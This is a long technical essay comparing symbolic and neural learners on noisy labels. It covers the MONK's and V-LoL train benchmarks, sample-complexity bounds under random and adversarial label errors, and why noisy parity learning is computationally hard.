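In the counting task, a robot belongs to the class if exactly two of its attributes have their first value. ID3, CN2 and mFOIL did barely better on it than a program that answers "no" to everything, although every label was correct. The networks trained on the same 169 examples classified every robot correctly. A network needs only two hidden units for this, one that switches on when at least two attributes have their first value and one that switches on when at least three do. The robot belongs if the first unit is on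 and the second is off.

In plain logic, the rule needs 15 alternatives, one for each pair of attributes, and each alternative must also state that the other four attributes do not have their first value. Assistant Professional built a tree with 57 leaves, or about three training examples per leaf. Sašo Džeroski, who ran mFOIL, blamed its poor result on having few examples for each alternative and on mFOIL's preference for short rules.

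AQ17-DCI builds new attributes from a list of functions, and it solved the task because one of those functions counts the attributes that have a given value. With this count as an attribute, the whole rule becomes "exactly two attributes have their first value". Adding that function turned failure into a perfect score on the same examples and labels.

The matching task has the same problem to a lesser degree. mFOIL can express "head shape = body shape" as a single condition, but an ordinary decision tree has to test for round heads with round bodies, square heads with square bodies and so on. A second version of ID3 in the same comparison scored only 83%.

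### Six wrong labels among 122

The MONK's task with wrong labels directly tests the common claim that neural networks tolerate them better than symbolic learners do, and the result contradicts it. Several symbolic learners found the exact rule, but none of the three networks did.

Two of the networks scored 97.2%, which is 12 mistakes out of 432 robots. Exactly 12 robots have a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body, and they are the only ones that need the "green and sword" part of the rule. A learner that keeps only "not blue and not octagonal" gets these 12 wrong and everything else right. One of the symbolic programs, AQ17-FCLS, returned this shorter rule and also scored 97.2%. The two networks probably made the same mistakes.

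A random training set of 122 would contain only three or four of the 12 robots on average, and there were six wrong labels. The learner therefore had to accept a small group of real exceptions while rejecting a larger number of errors. MaxSynth's score counts literals plus mistakes. Adding "green and sword" would add three literals and correct about three examples, which would leave the score nearly unchanged.

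Unlike the errors, the exceptions share a simple description. AQ14-NT, a program from the same family as AQ17, uses this difference. It learns rules, drops those that cover few examples, deletes the training examples that only the dropped rules covered, and learns again. After two rounds, it classified all 432 robots correctly. The researchers who ran it wrote that they were "somewhat surprised" by such a high score on noisy data.

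Weight decay cut the backpropagation network's mistakes from 30 to 12, so some of the original mistakes probably came from fitting wrong labels. Some symbolic learners did worse than the networks, including CN2, which made 47 mistakes.

The comparison has several weaknesses. It used one training set with one set of six errors, and the gap between the best rule learners and the best networks was 12 robots. The organisers had supplied the test data along with the training data. The researchers who ran the AQ programs knew that 5% of the labels were wrong, and they ran only the programs they thought suited each task. For AQ17-FCLS, these researchers tried several error tolerances and reported the one that worked best.

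The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MONK's Problems* (1992) page, which still distributes the data, repeats the organisers' argument that the comparison is less biased than most because each method's advocates ran it themselves. This protects against researchers running a rival's method badly, but not against them tuning their own method to a test set they can see.

### Trains as pictures

The robots and soybeans came as lists of attributes, which suits symbolic learners. Helff, Stammer and colleagues (2023), in *V-LoL*, turned Michalski's trains into computer-generated images, so that networks could learn from the pictures and symbolic learners from descriptions of the same trains. They used three rules for what makes a train eastbound:

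- **Theory X:** the train has a short car with a closed roof, or a barrel somewhere behind a golden vase.
- **Numerical:** the train has a car whose position in the train equals both its number of loads and its number of axles.
- **Complex:** the train meets any one of three conditions, which compare the positions, loads, axles, lengths and colours of its cars.

Half the trains are eastbound, so guessing scores 50%. The neural learners were two convolutional networks (ResNet18 and EfficientNet) and a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The symbolic learners were Aleph and Popper.

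The table shows the networks' accuracy on Theory X with correct labels.

| Network | 100 images | 1,000 images | 8,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 87% | 99.6% |
| EfficientNet | 74% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Vision Transformer | 63% | 84% | 97% |

The main comparison used 100, 1,000 and 10,000 training images. With 100 images, the networks did badly, while the rule-learning systems could still learn effectively. With 10,000, the networks improved greatly, but the extra data made the rule learners' searches harder to finish, even though every label was correct. Popper got stuck in endless loops, and Aleph's running time and memory use grew exponentially with the number of examples.

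These results support the claim that symbolic learners need fewer examples, but the learners did not start with the same information. In their pure form, Aleph and Popper received perfect descriptions of every train, so they never had to work out from the pixels that a shape was a barrel. Helff and colleagues also tested them on descriptions produced by an image-recognition network, which makes the task fairer. But they had trained that network on 10,000 other train images in which every car's attributes were labelled, so a system that learns a rule from 100 images this way has used 10,100 images in total.

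The networks also had help, because all three had already been trained on ImageNet and did not have to learn basic visual features from 100 pictures. But training on ImageNet teaches a network to recognise objects such as dogs and cars, and gives it little practice in comparing a car's position with its number of axles.

How easily the learner's language can express the rule matters here too. The networks managed Theory X reasonably well with 1,000 images but did much worse on the numerical and complex rules. For Aleph, the numerical rule is short because the vocabulary includes each car's position, number of loads and number of axles. Its four conditions are that the train has a car and that the car's position, number of loads and number of axles all equal the same number *N*. A network must learn from the labels alone that these quantities matter, and then count them in the image.

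### Right answers from the wrong rule

Helff and colleagues also checked whether the learners had found the true rule or only one that usually gave the same answers. In one test, they swapped the two loads in westbound trains that had a barrel in front of a golden vase. This puts the barrel behind the vase, so Theory X makes the train eastbound. In a second test, they removed all the roofs from eastbound trains that had a barrel behind a vase and closed roofs on both cars. These trains stay eastbound because of their loads. The table shows accuracy before and after each change.

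| Learner | Swapping the loads | Removing the roofs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 85% → 30% | 99% → 29% |
| EfficientNet | 84% → 46% | 99.7% → 49% |
| Vision Transformer | 79% → 49% | 99% → 51% |
| Popper, perfect descriptions | 96% → 4% | 100% → 36% |
| Aleph, perfect descriptions | 100% → 98% | 100% → 100% |

The networks relied heavily on roofs and often ignored the order of the loads, which is understandable because a short closed car is simpler and easier to see than the order of two objects. But Popper made the same mistake more severely, despite perfect descriptions and correct labels. After the swap, it recognised only 4% of the eastbound trains, so it had evidently learned the part of the rule about short closed cars and little or nothing about the loads. Because it favours short programs, it probably did not reach the longer part of the rule.

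The same thing happened with the green jackets and swords in the MONK's problem. When a rule has a common part and a rarer one, either kind of learner can score well while missing the rarer part. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this, because the rarer cases are as rare in the test examples as in the training examples.

### Trains with flipped labels

For the noise test, Helff and colleagues flipped a share of the training labels at random and left the images and descriptions unchanged. This isolated the effect of label errors, which the 1991 experiment on five datasets did not do.

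Every learner lost accuracy. The networks all lost similar amounts, slightly less than the systems based on ILP. But on the numerical and complex rules, Aleph still finished ahead of the networks despite losing a lot of accuracy, because it had started so far ahead. On Theory X, αILP, a hybrid that learns logic rules by gradient training, lost the least. Popper fell almost to chance, and many of its runs failed.

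The difference between Popper and Aleph comes from how they treat errors. Flipped labels leave a strict learner such as Popper with few acceptable programs or none. Aleph can be set to ignore small groups of examples. Helff and colleagues required each of its rules to cover at least three eastbound trains, so it could not add a rule to fit a single mislabelled train.

The networks also trained under conditions that made it hard to average out wrong labels. Unless the researchers stated otherwise, each network made 25 passes through a training set of 1,000 images. Rolnick's networks needed more than 1,000 correct labels under heavy noise, even for handwritten digits, an easier task than comparing the cars of a train.

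Neither side was at its best. The networks had few images and only a falling learning rate to protect against memorisation. The symbolic systems were a strict learner and a system from 2001, and Helff and colleagues did not include a newer error-tolerant system such as MaxSynth.

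## How many examples would an ideal learner need when some labels are wrong?

When Helff and colleagues flipped labels on their trains, every learner lost accuracy. Better learners could have avoided some of that loss, but not all of it, because flipping labels removes information from the data. The unavoidable part is the loss that would remain for a learner with unlimited computing time, which could check every rule in its hypothesis space against every example. Such a learner is often far too slow to run, but the number of examples it needs depends only on the information in the data.

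### Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) works out how many examples are needed when label errors are random. Its running example is a customs official learning to recognise smugglers by sight. During training, officers search every traveller and tell the official who was smuggling. They sometimes miss a hidden stash, or blame an innocent traveller after someone else hid contraband in their bag. The official sees every traveller correctly, but each label is wrong with a probability η below one half.

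A consistent learner may find that no rule fits such data. Angluin and Laird used minimum disagreement instead, so their learner picks whichever rule contradicts the fewest examples. They proved that this works for any finite hypothesis space that contains the true rule. In the form that Diochnos gives, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

random examples, where |H| is the number of rules. Any rule with the fewest disagreements is then wrong on less than a fraction ε of new inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ.

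The proof uses the disagreement rates worked out earlier, which are η for the true rule and η + *e*(1 − 2η) for a rule that is wrong on a fraction *e* of inputs. Every bad rule's rate is therefore at least ε(1 − 2η) higher than the true rule's. With ε = 0.1 and a noise rate of 25%, the true rule disagrees with 25% of labels and every bad rule with at least 30%. If every rule's measured rate is within half that gap, or 2.5 percentage points, of its expected rate, no bad rule can have a lower measured rate than the true rule. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, puts the chance of a larger error for any one rule at no more than 2e^(−mε²(1−2η)²/2). Multiplying this by |H| and requiring the result to be at most δ gives the formula.

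For a million rules, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 3,500 examples even when every label is correct, whereas elimination needed only 168. The formula gives a larger number because its proof separately estimates how often each rule disagrees with the labels. To tell which of two rules fits the labels better, only the examples on which they differ matter. If both rules call a train eastbound, a wrong label on that train counts against both equally.

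Take 500 examples, a noise rate of 25%, and a bad rule that is wrong on 10% of inputs. It differs from the true rule on about 50 examples, and about 37 of those labels will side with the true rule. The bad rule can draw level only if at least half of the 50 labels are wrong. The chance of that, for any bad rule, is at most e^(−εm(1 − 2√(η(1−η)))), so it is enough to have

m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / (ε(1 − 2√(η(1 − η))))

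examples. With no noise, this is exactly the bound for a consistent learner. Laird had found a bound of this kind by 1987, in which the number of examples grows with 1/ε and not with 1/ε².

This saving depends on the errors being random. Balcan and Haghtalab (2020) explain in *Noise in Classification* that without any assumptions about the errors, the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε². For a target error of 1%, that is roughly a hundred times as much data, which they point out is often unavailable in fields such as medical imaging.

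### What random errors multiply

Random flips multiply the gap between good and bad rules by 1 − 2η. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so it grows with the noise rate as 1/(1 − 2η)². The table lists this factor and the number of examples each formula gives for a million rules, again with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Noise rate | 1/(1 − 2η)² | Examples, estimating each rule separately | Examples, comparing rules directly |
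|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 3,500 | 168 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 4,300 | 298 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 5,500 | 420 |
| 25% | 4 | 14,000 | 1,250 |
| 40% | 25 | 87,500 | 8,300 |

In the last column, the increase over clean data is between one and two times the factor in the second column.

No method can avoid this factor. The proof uses the VC dimension, *d*, which measures the richness of a hypothesis space as the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. It is never more than log₂|H|, so at most 19 for a million rules. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that, under random errors, the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to d/(ε(1 − 2η)²), even for a learner that receives its examples as quantum states. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* shows that minimum disagreement needs no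 more examples than this, apart from logarithmic factors.

Random errors therefore multiply the number of examples needed but do not rule out learning from few. At a noise rate of 5%, the multiplier is less than two. In the earlier case, with correct labels, 25 examples were enough to find the true rule among a million when every wrong rule was wrong on half of inputs. For that case, direct comparison needs 51 examples at a noise rate of 5%, 76 at 10% and 243 at 25%. A consistent learner with 25 examples and 5% noise would reject the true rule 72% of the time.

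### When nobody knows the noise rate

The learner can count disagreements without knowing the noise rate η. It needs η only to tell when it has enough examples, and Angluin and Laird showed that it can estimate a safe upper limit on η from the same kind of data. On average, the true rule disagrees with the labels at a rate of η and no rule does better, so the lowest disagreement rate in the hypothesis space is an estimate of η.

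Their procedure guesses an upper limit on the share of wrong labels, starting at 25%, then 37.5%, then 43.75%, halving the distance to 50% each time. For each guess it draws a fresh, larger sample, and it stops when the best rule's disagreement rate is below the guess by a set margin. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong and there are a million rules. In Diochnos's version, the first round takes about 580 examples and stops only if some rule disagrees with fewer than 12.5% of them. The best rule will disagree with about 20%, so the procedure goes on to 37.5%. The second round takes about 2,400 examples and has a threshold of 31.25%. The best rule is easily below that, so the procedure stops.

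The procedure's answer, "at most 37.5%", is a safe but cautious bound on the noise rate. It multiplies the number of examples required by 16, whereas the true rate of 20% multiplies it by 2.8, so the learner would collect nearly six times as many examples as it needs. Diochnos proves that, when the procedure succeeds, the learner never collects more than 16 times as many as it needs. The estimate also assumes that the hypothesis space contains the true rule. If it doesn't, the mistakes of the best available rule look like noise.

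### Keeping every rule and weighting it

Minimum disagreement returns one rule, even if another rule disagrees with only one more label. A Bayesian learner keeps all the rules and gives each a weight. The starting weights, called the prior, express how plausible each rule is before any data. For every example, the learner multiplies a rule's weight by 1 − η if the rule predicts the label and by η if it does not. At a noise rate η of 10%, a disagreement therefore leaves a rule with one-ninth the weight that an agreement would. To label a new input, the learner adds up the weights of the rules that predict each label and picks the label with the larger total.

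With η = 0 this is elimination, because a single disagreement permanently sets a rule's weight to zero. With a higher η, the true rule loses weight when a label is wrong and regains its share as correct labels lower the weights of competing rules. Minimizing Handa and Rinard's loss makes the same trade-off but selects only the rule with the most weight.

Suppose the Bayesian learner gives the true rule a starting weight of *w* and incurs a penalty of −ln(*p*) for each label, where *p* is the probability it gave that label beforehand. The probability it gives to a whole series of labels is the weighted sum of the probabilities that all the rules give, so it is at least *w* times the probability that the true rule gives. The learner's total penalty is therefore at most ln(1/*w*) more than that of someone who knew the true rule from the start, however long the series. For a million equally weighted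 rules, this limit is about 13.8.

This also limits how often the learner favours the wrong answer. The true rule gives the correct label a probability of 1 − η, and a learner that favours the other label gives it less than one half. Each such lapse costs an average extra penalty of at least (1 − 2η)²/2, so the expected number of lapses is at most

2 ln(1/w) / (1 − 2η)².

For the million rules, this comes to 28 with clean labels, 34 at 5% noise, 111 at 25% and 691 at 40%. Noise increases the number by the same factor as for minimum disagreement, and the inputs can arrive in any order.

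In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that considers every possible computer program instead of a hand-picked set of hypotheses. It gives a program of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose a computer could simulate the process that produces the data, including its random errors, and the shortest program for doing so has K bits. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected sum of the squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones is then at most (K ln 2)/2, or about 0.35K, over an endless series of predictions.

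If K is 100 bits, the total is at most 35. The predictor would favour the wrong label at most about 139 times on average with clean labels and 555 times with 25% noise. Adding label noise makes the program only slightly longer, because it has to encode the noise rate but not each wrong label.

Nobody can build this predictor. Weighting a program requires knowing whether it reproduces the labels seen so far, but some programs take extremely long to print the next label and others never print it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. Running more programs for longer gives a better approximation, but nobody can calculate how much weight is still missing.

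The value of K also depends on the programming language. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters over millions of predictions but can outweigh the evidence from ten examples. "Even" is a very short program in a language with a built-in test for divisibility and a longer one in a language that can only count. In learning from few examples, choosing the language has the same role as choosing the background knowledge in ILP, so someone has to supply an inductive bias even for Solomonoff's predictor.

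### How a real network compares

The MNIST experiments of Rolnick and colleagues allow a rough check of the factor 1/(1 − 2η)². Let α be the number of random labels for each correct one. With two classes, half of the random labels would be right by chance, so the noise rate η would be α/(2(1 + α)) and the factor would equal (1 + α)² exactly. Between α = 10 and α = 50, (1 + α)² grew 21-fold, and the total number of images needed grew 23-fold.

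The square law is only approximate for MNIST, however, because MNIST has ten classes. Comparing rules directly, as above, gives a predicted increase of about 17.5 times, though this is a rough calculation that does not appear in the paper. The published totals are based on round figures, so they are not precise enough to show which prediction is closer.

As the labels became noisier, the number of examples the network needed thus grew at close to the rate that theory gives for an ideal learner. This result concerns only growth, so a network could match that rate exactly and still need a hundred times as many examples as the ideal learner at every noise rate. But it does suggest that networks also need the extra examples that random errors make necessary for an ideal learner. For a symbolic learner that minimises disagreements with the labels, noise would multiply the number of examples needed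 by about the same factor, but the starting number would be smaller if its rule language suits the task.

### Errors that someone chooses

The bounds above assume that every label has the same chance of being wrong. If the chance varies, the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels may be false, even when the average chance is below one half. Angluin and Laird give an example with only two inputs, *a* and *b*, which both belong to the class. Input *a* makes up 10% of the data and has the wrong label 60% of the time, while *b* makes up 90% and has the wrong label 48% of the time. The true rule, "both belong", disagrees with 49.2% of labels, while the false rule, "only *b* belongs", disagrees with 47.2%. A learner that minimizes disagreements therefore tends to choose the false rule, and more data makes that choice more likely.

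Minimum disagreement copes well with an adversary who can change only randomly selected labels. Diochnos proves this by treating the errors as if random noise first flipped every label the adversary may touch, and the adversary then restored some of them. Each restored label removes one disagreement from the true rule and at most one from any bad rule, so the true rule's lead never shrinks. The number of examples that is enough for random errors is therefore also enough against this adversary.

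An adversary who controls the inputs as well as the labels can do much more harm. The limit of ε/(1 + ε) given earlier for this case comes from Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, and it holds no matter how many examples or how much time the learner has. Diochnos's version of the proof uses two inputs. One has a known label and makes up 95% of the honest data, and the other makes up 5% and could belong to either class. The adversary controls 4.76% of the examples and always shows the rare input with the wrong label. Honest examples of the rare input also make up 4.76% of the total (5% of the remaining 95.24%), so the learner sees it with both labels equally often, whichever is correct. A wrong guess gives the learner an error of 5%.

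Kearns and Li say that 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% error in the data. They also show that choosing the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest examples succeeds if the error rate in the data is below a quarter of the target error ε and the sample is large enough. The tolerable error rate is therefore roughly proportional to the target error.

They also found that wrong labels do far more harm to a learner that sees only positive examples, as some ILP systems do. Suppose a rule requires one of 21 yes-or-no attributes to be "yes", and the learner has to find out which. Nearly all the positive examples have "yes" for everything, and a few have a single "no" somewhere. The required attribute is the only one that is never "no". If some negative examples with "no" for that attribute are mislabeled as positive, the learner can no longer tell which attribute is required.

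When learning rules that require a set of attributes, a learner that sees only positive examples cannot tolerate an error rate of ε/(n − 1) or more, where ε is the target error and *n* is the number of attributes. With 21 attributes and a target error of 5%, that limit is one example in 400. It applies to random label errors as well as malicious ones. A learner that also sees negative examples can learn the same rules at any random noise rate below one half.

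Another question is how low the error can go when an adversary controls a fixed share of the data. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many algorithms can reach any accuracy short of perfection under random errors, but in several adversarial models the noise rate is essentially a lower limit on the error. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, found the exact limits for the main models. They depend on whether the learner must give a fixed answer for each input or may answer at random, for instance "yes" with a probability of 70%. The table gives the lowest error that a learner can guarantee to approach when the adversary controls 5% of the data.

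| What the adversary can do | Fixed answers | Randomised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Replace input and label at random positions | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Choose which examples to replace, input and label | 10% | 7.5% |
| Choose which examples to replace, but the learner knows how common each input is | 10% | 5% |
| Choose which labels to change, leaving inputs alone | 10% | 5% |

The 10% figure arises when two candidate rules differ on a single input that makes up 10% of the data. By changing half of that input's labels, which is 5% of the data, the adversary makes both rules fit equally well. A learner that gives a fixed answer for that input risks being wrong on the whole 10%, while one that tosses a coin is wrong on 5% on average. Blanc points out that fixed answers do worse only because of such common inputs. Without them, one can convert a randomised learner into a fixed rule with about the same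 error.

More labels from the same source do not lower any of these limits. Reaching them takes a moderate number of examples, which for the first two rows grows in proportion to *d* and to the inverse square of the error the learner accepts above the limit. In those rows, the learner mixes majority votes of up to seven rules. In the third row, unlabeled inputs that the adversary has not touched do help. With enough of them, the best guaranteed error against an adversary who picks the examples falls from 7.5% to 5%.

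## When is the ideal learner too slow to run?

A real learner usually cannot check every rule against every example as the ideal learner does, so it needs a shortcut. For some problems, the only fast shortcut fails once a few labels are wrong, even though the examples still contain enough information to identify the rule. On these problems, there is a trade-off between learning from few examples and tolerating errors because computing time is limited.

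### Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements

Angluin and Laird proved that minimum disagreement needs a modest number of examples, but also that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is intractable in general. A puzzle about museum guards shows why the search can be intractable even when the rules are very simple.

A museum wants to post as few guards as possible, each in a hall, so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. To turn this into a learning problem, give each example one yes-or-no attribute per hall. A rule is a list of halls, and it accepts an example that has "yes" for every hall on the list. The training set has two parts:

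- For each corridor, there is a negative example with "no" for the two halls that the corridor joins and "yes" for the rest. A rule correctly rejects it only if one of those two halls is on the list.
- For each hall, there is a positive example with "no" for that hall alone. A rule wrongly rejects it if that hall is on the list.

Each guard therefore adds one disagreement, and so does each unwatched corridor. Adding a guard to an unwatched corridor never raises the total, so the fewest possible disagreements equals the smallest number of guards that can watch every corridor. Computer scientists call this puzzle vertex cover and have proved it NP-complete. A method that solved every case in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the puzzle's size) would lead to polynomial-time methods for thousands of other hard problems. The solvers inside MaxSynth and ILASP often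 succeed on small or well-structured cases, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every case.

In the puzzle, someone chose the labels deliberately. When label errors are random, a learner can often find the true rule without minimising disagreements. Angluin and Laird gave a fast algorithm for list rules like these that works at any noise rate below one half.

There has also been progress on arbitrary labels. A halfspace is a rule that compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, as a network with no hidden layer does. *Efficient Proper Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces* (Neeman, 2026) gives an algorithm for uniformly random input bits with any labels. It finds a halfspace whose error is within ε of the lowest error any halfspace achieves. From random examples alone, its running time grows more slowly than exponentially in the number of bits for any fixed ε.

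### Four clean examples of a parity

Parity functions are the clearest example of the computational problem. A parity function labels an input 1 if a chosen subset of its *n* bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to work out which of the 2^n possible subsets was chosen.

For four bits, let s₁ be 1 if the first bit is chosen and 0 otherwise, and likewise for s₂, s₃ and s₄. Each example then gives an equation in which 1 + 1 counts as 0, because it only matters whether the sum is odd or even.

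| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 0011 | 0 | s₃ + s₄ = 0 |
| 1011 | 1 | s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 1 |

Adding the last two equations cancels s₃ and s₄ and leaves s₁ = 1. The first equation then gives s₂ = 0, the second gives s₃ = 1 and the third gives s₄ = 1, so the chosen bits are the first, third and fourth. This is Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations. For 100 bits it needs a few more than 100 random examples and about a million simple steps, although there are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible parities.

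If the third label is wrong, its equation becomes s₃ + s₄ = 1. The same steps then give s₁ = 0, s₂ = 1, s₃ = 0 and s₄ = 1, which is the parity of the second and fourth bits. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so this answer is no more accurate than tossing a coin. A learner can't detect the mistake from the four examples, because every possible set of labels for these inputs fits exactly one parity.

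### Why adding examples spreads the errors

The equation for s₁ came from adding two labels. Such a sum is correct if both labels are right or both are wrong. In general, a sum of *s* labels is wrong when an odd number of them are wrong, and the probability of that is

1/2 − (1/2)(1 − 2η)^s.

At a noise rate η of one quarter, a single label is wrong 25% of the time, a sum of two 37.5% of the time, and a sum of ten 49.95% of the time. A majority vote over sums of ten labels would need about 5.7 million sums to be right 99% of the time. With 100 bits, elimination typically adds about 50 labels to get each answer, so a vote would need more than 2^100 sums.

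The obstacle is computation rather than data. At 25% noise, comparing rules directly needs about 1,040 examples to identify a 100-bit parity with 95% confidence, compared with about 105 when the labels are clean. But it requires scoring 2^100 parities, which would take about 40,000 years on a machine that scored a billion billion of them per second.

A better search picks 100 examples at random, solves them as if they were clean, and tests the result on the remaining examples. The noise-tolerant version of Metagol learned from random subsets in a similar way. At 25% noise, all 100 labels are right about once in three trillion attempts, and a large computer cluster could make that many. For 200 bits the chance is one in 10^25, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of bits.

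*Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, gives the classic improvement, which is to add together fewer examples. The learner cuts each 100-bit input into four blocks of 25 bits and groups the examples that match on the last block. Adding two examples from the same group turns that block into zeros. After two more rounds, for the third and second blocks, only the first block can contain 1s, and each result is a sum of eight examples instead of about 50. If there are enough results, one of them is likely to be 1000...0, and its label is an estimate of s₁. The learner repeats this with new examples until a majority vote is reliable, and then does the same for the other bits.

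For *n* bits and any fixed noise rate below one half, the running time is 2^O(n/log n), where the O hides a constant factor. That is slightly better than exponential, but the number of examples grows at the same rate. With 100 bits and 25% noise, the plain version of the method would use tens of trillions of examples to determine a single bit, although about 1,040 contain enough information to determine all 100. Refined versions reuse examples and need far fewer. Blum and colleagues point out that much shorter sums usually exist among the examples. A fast way to find sums close to the shortest would, they note, cut the time to 2^O(√n), but the search for such sums is itself hard.

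When the inputs are uniformly random, adversarial label errors are not much harder to handle than random ones. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) notes that known methods convert a parity with adversarial errors into one with random errors, so the algorithm above then applies.

### Learning from averages

Kearns (1998) asked which learners can be made robust to random errors automatically. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* defines a statistical query learner, which can only query how often a property holds among correctly labelled examples and receives each answer to within a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. Anyone with a large enough sample can answer its queries by counting.

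A learner of list rules can estimate, for each attribute, how often the attribute is "no" while the label is positive. This never happens for an attribute that the rule requires, so the learner keeps every attribute whose estimate is close to zero.

The learner can still recover the answers to the same questions when a quarter of the labels are wrong (η = 0.25). Suppose each attribute is "no" in half of the inputs. For a required attribute, all of those inputs are truly negative, so flipping a quarter of their labels makes 12.5% of all examples both "no" and positive. For an attribute where the true share of such examples is 10%, the noisy share is three quarters of that 10% plus one quarter of the remaining 40%, or 17.5%. The learner subtracts 12.5 points from each noisy share and divides by 1 − 2η, which is one half, to recover 0% and 10%.

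Kearns's proof does this for every possible question. It separates the inputs for which the label affects the answer from those for which it does not. Errors leave the second group alone. In the first group, a flipped label reverses the answer, so the noisy frequency is

(1 − η) × true frequency + η × (size of the group − true frequency),

and the learner can solve this for the true frequency. It needs to know η, or try a series of values for it. Dividing by 1 − 2η also magnifies any sampling error, so the learner needs more examples by about the same factor as the ideal learner does.

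Kearns used this method to convert learners for practically every kind of rule known to be efficiently learnable from clean labels. Parity was the notable exception, and Kearns proved that no statistical query learner can learn it efficiently.

This is because the learner finds out almost nothing about a parity from each question. If inputs are again uniformly random, each question has a baseline answer, which is the answer it would get if the labels were coin tosses. Parseval's identity, a standard result about averages, implies that fewer than 1/(4τ²) parities can move the answer from this baseline by more than the tolerance τ. With a tolerance of one percentage point, fewer than 2,500 parities can do so. The baseline is an acceptable reply for every other parity, so a learner that receives it rules out fewer than 2,500 parities. With 100 bits, it would need about 5 × 10^26 questions to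 cover all the parities.

This proof does not depend on any unproved assumption about computation. The learner can get around this limit only by asking for extremely precise answers, which takes an impractically large number of examples. Asking about small groups of examples does not help much either. Blum and colleagues proved that if a learner can do noticeably better than guessing by asking about groups of up to about log *n* examples, it can also do so by asking about single examples.

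Gaussian elimination avoids the problem by using each example as an exact equation, but this also means that one wrong label ruins it. Their own algorithm also uses more than averages, since it adds examples together before using any labels. They used it to prove for the first time that some rules can be learned efficiently from noisy labels but not from statistical queries. These rules are parities whose chosen bits all lie among the first log *n* × log log *n* or so.

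Some symbolic learners also depend on averages. A program that grows a decision tree scores each test by the proportions of labels on either side of it. If the label is the parity of two or more random bits, testing any single bit leaves both sides half ones and half zeros, so the scores don't distinguish the bits that determine the label from irrelevant ones. A symbolic learner's ability to avoid this problem therefore depends on whether it scores whole rules or builds them up from pieces.

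### Neural networks on parities

A network trained on large batches also works from averages, so it is close to a statistical query learner and should struggle with parities.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on sparse parities, in which only *k* of the *n* bits matter, with *n* set to 10, 20 or 30 and *k* to 2, 3 or 4. For some learning rate, each of their 15 main network designs learned every parity perfectly within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as *n* to a power proportional to *k*.

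These problems are small enough to search exhaustively. There are only 27,405 ways to choose four bits out of 30, so the search is quick, and about 20 clean random examples are enough to identify the right choice with 95% confidence. The networks received new examples at every step and took many thousands of steps on the harder cases. Their running time grew even faster on larger problems. Barak and colleagues note that, for a constant level of noise, gradient training on any network needs a number of steps that grows as *n* to a power proportional to *k*.

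The error on new examples typically stayed near 50% for most of the training and then dropped suddenly. In a million runs of one set-up, none finished very early, whereas some would have done so by luck if the network had been searching at random. Barak and colleagues found that the average slopes for the weights on the chosen bits differ slightly from the slopes for the others. Many small pushes in the same direction gradually separate the two groups, long before the network's answers improve. This signal survives random label flips because it is an average, and Barak and colleagues' experiments and proofs also allow for some flipped labels.

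In 2024, Yiwen Kou, Zixiang Chen, Quanquan Gu and Sham Kakade made the number of examples more precise. They proved that a variant of gradient training that uses only the sign of each slope can learn the parity of *k* out of *n* bits from about n^(k−1) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on *k*. For four out of 30 bits, this is about 27,000 examples. The network therefore needs roughly a thousand times as many examples as an exhaustive search over the same rules.

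Kearns's theorem shows that every averaging learner fails on some parity, but it does not rule out a network that is good at a particular one, such as the parity of all the bits. In practice, ordinary networks fail on that one too. In 2025, Itamar Shoshani and Ohad Shamir proved that gradient training with slight random disturbances teaches a network with one hidden layer of standard units nothing useful about any parity that involves more than a certain number of bits.

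Training on one example at a time is the one real exception. Each step then contains information about that exact example, which averaging over a large batch would wash out. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that such training can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination, on a suitable network. But the network is highly contrived. Its designer has to know the algorithm beforehand and choose the connections and starting weights so that the updates carry out its steps. An imitation of Gaussian elimination would also be as vulnerable to wrong labels as the original, since a single one would corrupt its equations.

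### Hidden waves and lattice reduction

A second family of problems has the same structure, with real numbers in place of bits. Each input is a list of *d* random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The label is cos(2π × *z*), where *z* is a weighted sum of those numbers, and the learner has to find the weights. If the weights are large, this cosine wave rises and falls many times across the range of the data. Its peaks and troughs then largely cancel in averages over examples, so neither gradient training nor any other averaging method finds the weights efficiently.

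An exact method can recover them from *d* + 1 clean examples, as Min Jae Song, Ilias Zadik and Joan Bruna showed in 2021. It works in these steps:

1. The label fixes *z* up to its sign and an unknown whole number, because the wave repeats.
2. With *d* + 1 inputs of *d* numbers each, some weighted combination of the inputs must equal zero, and the learner can compute it.
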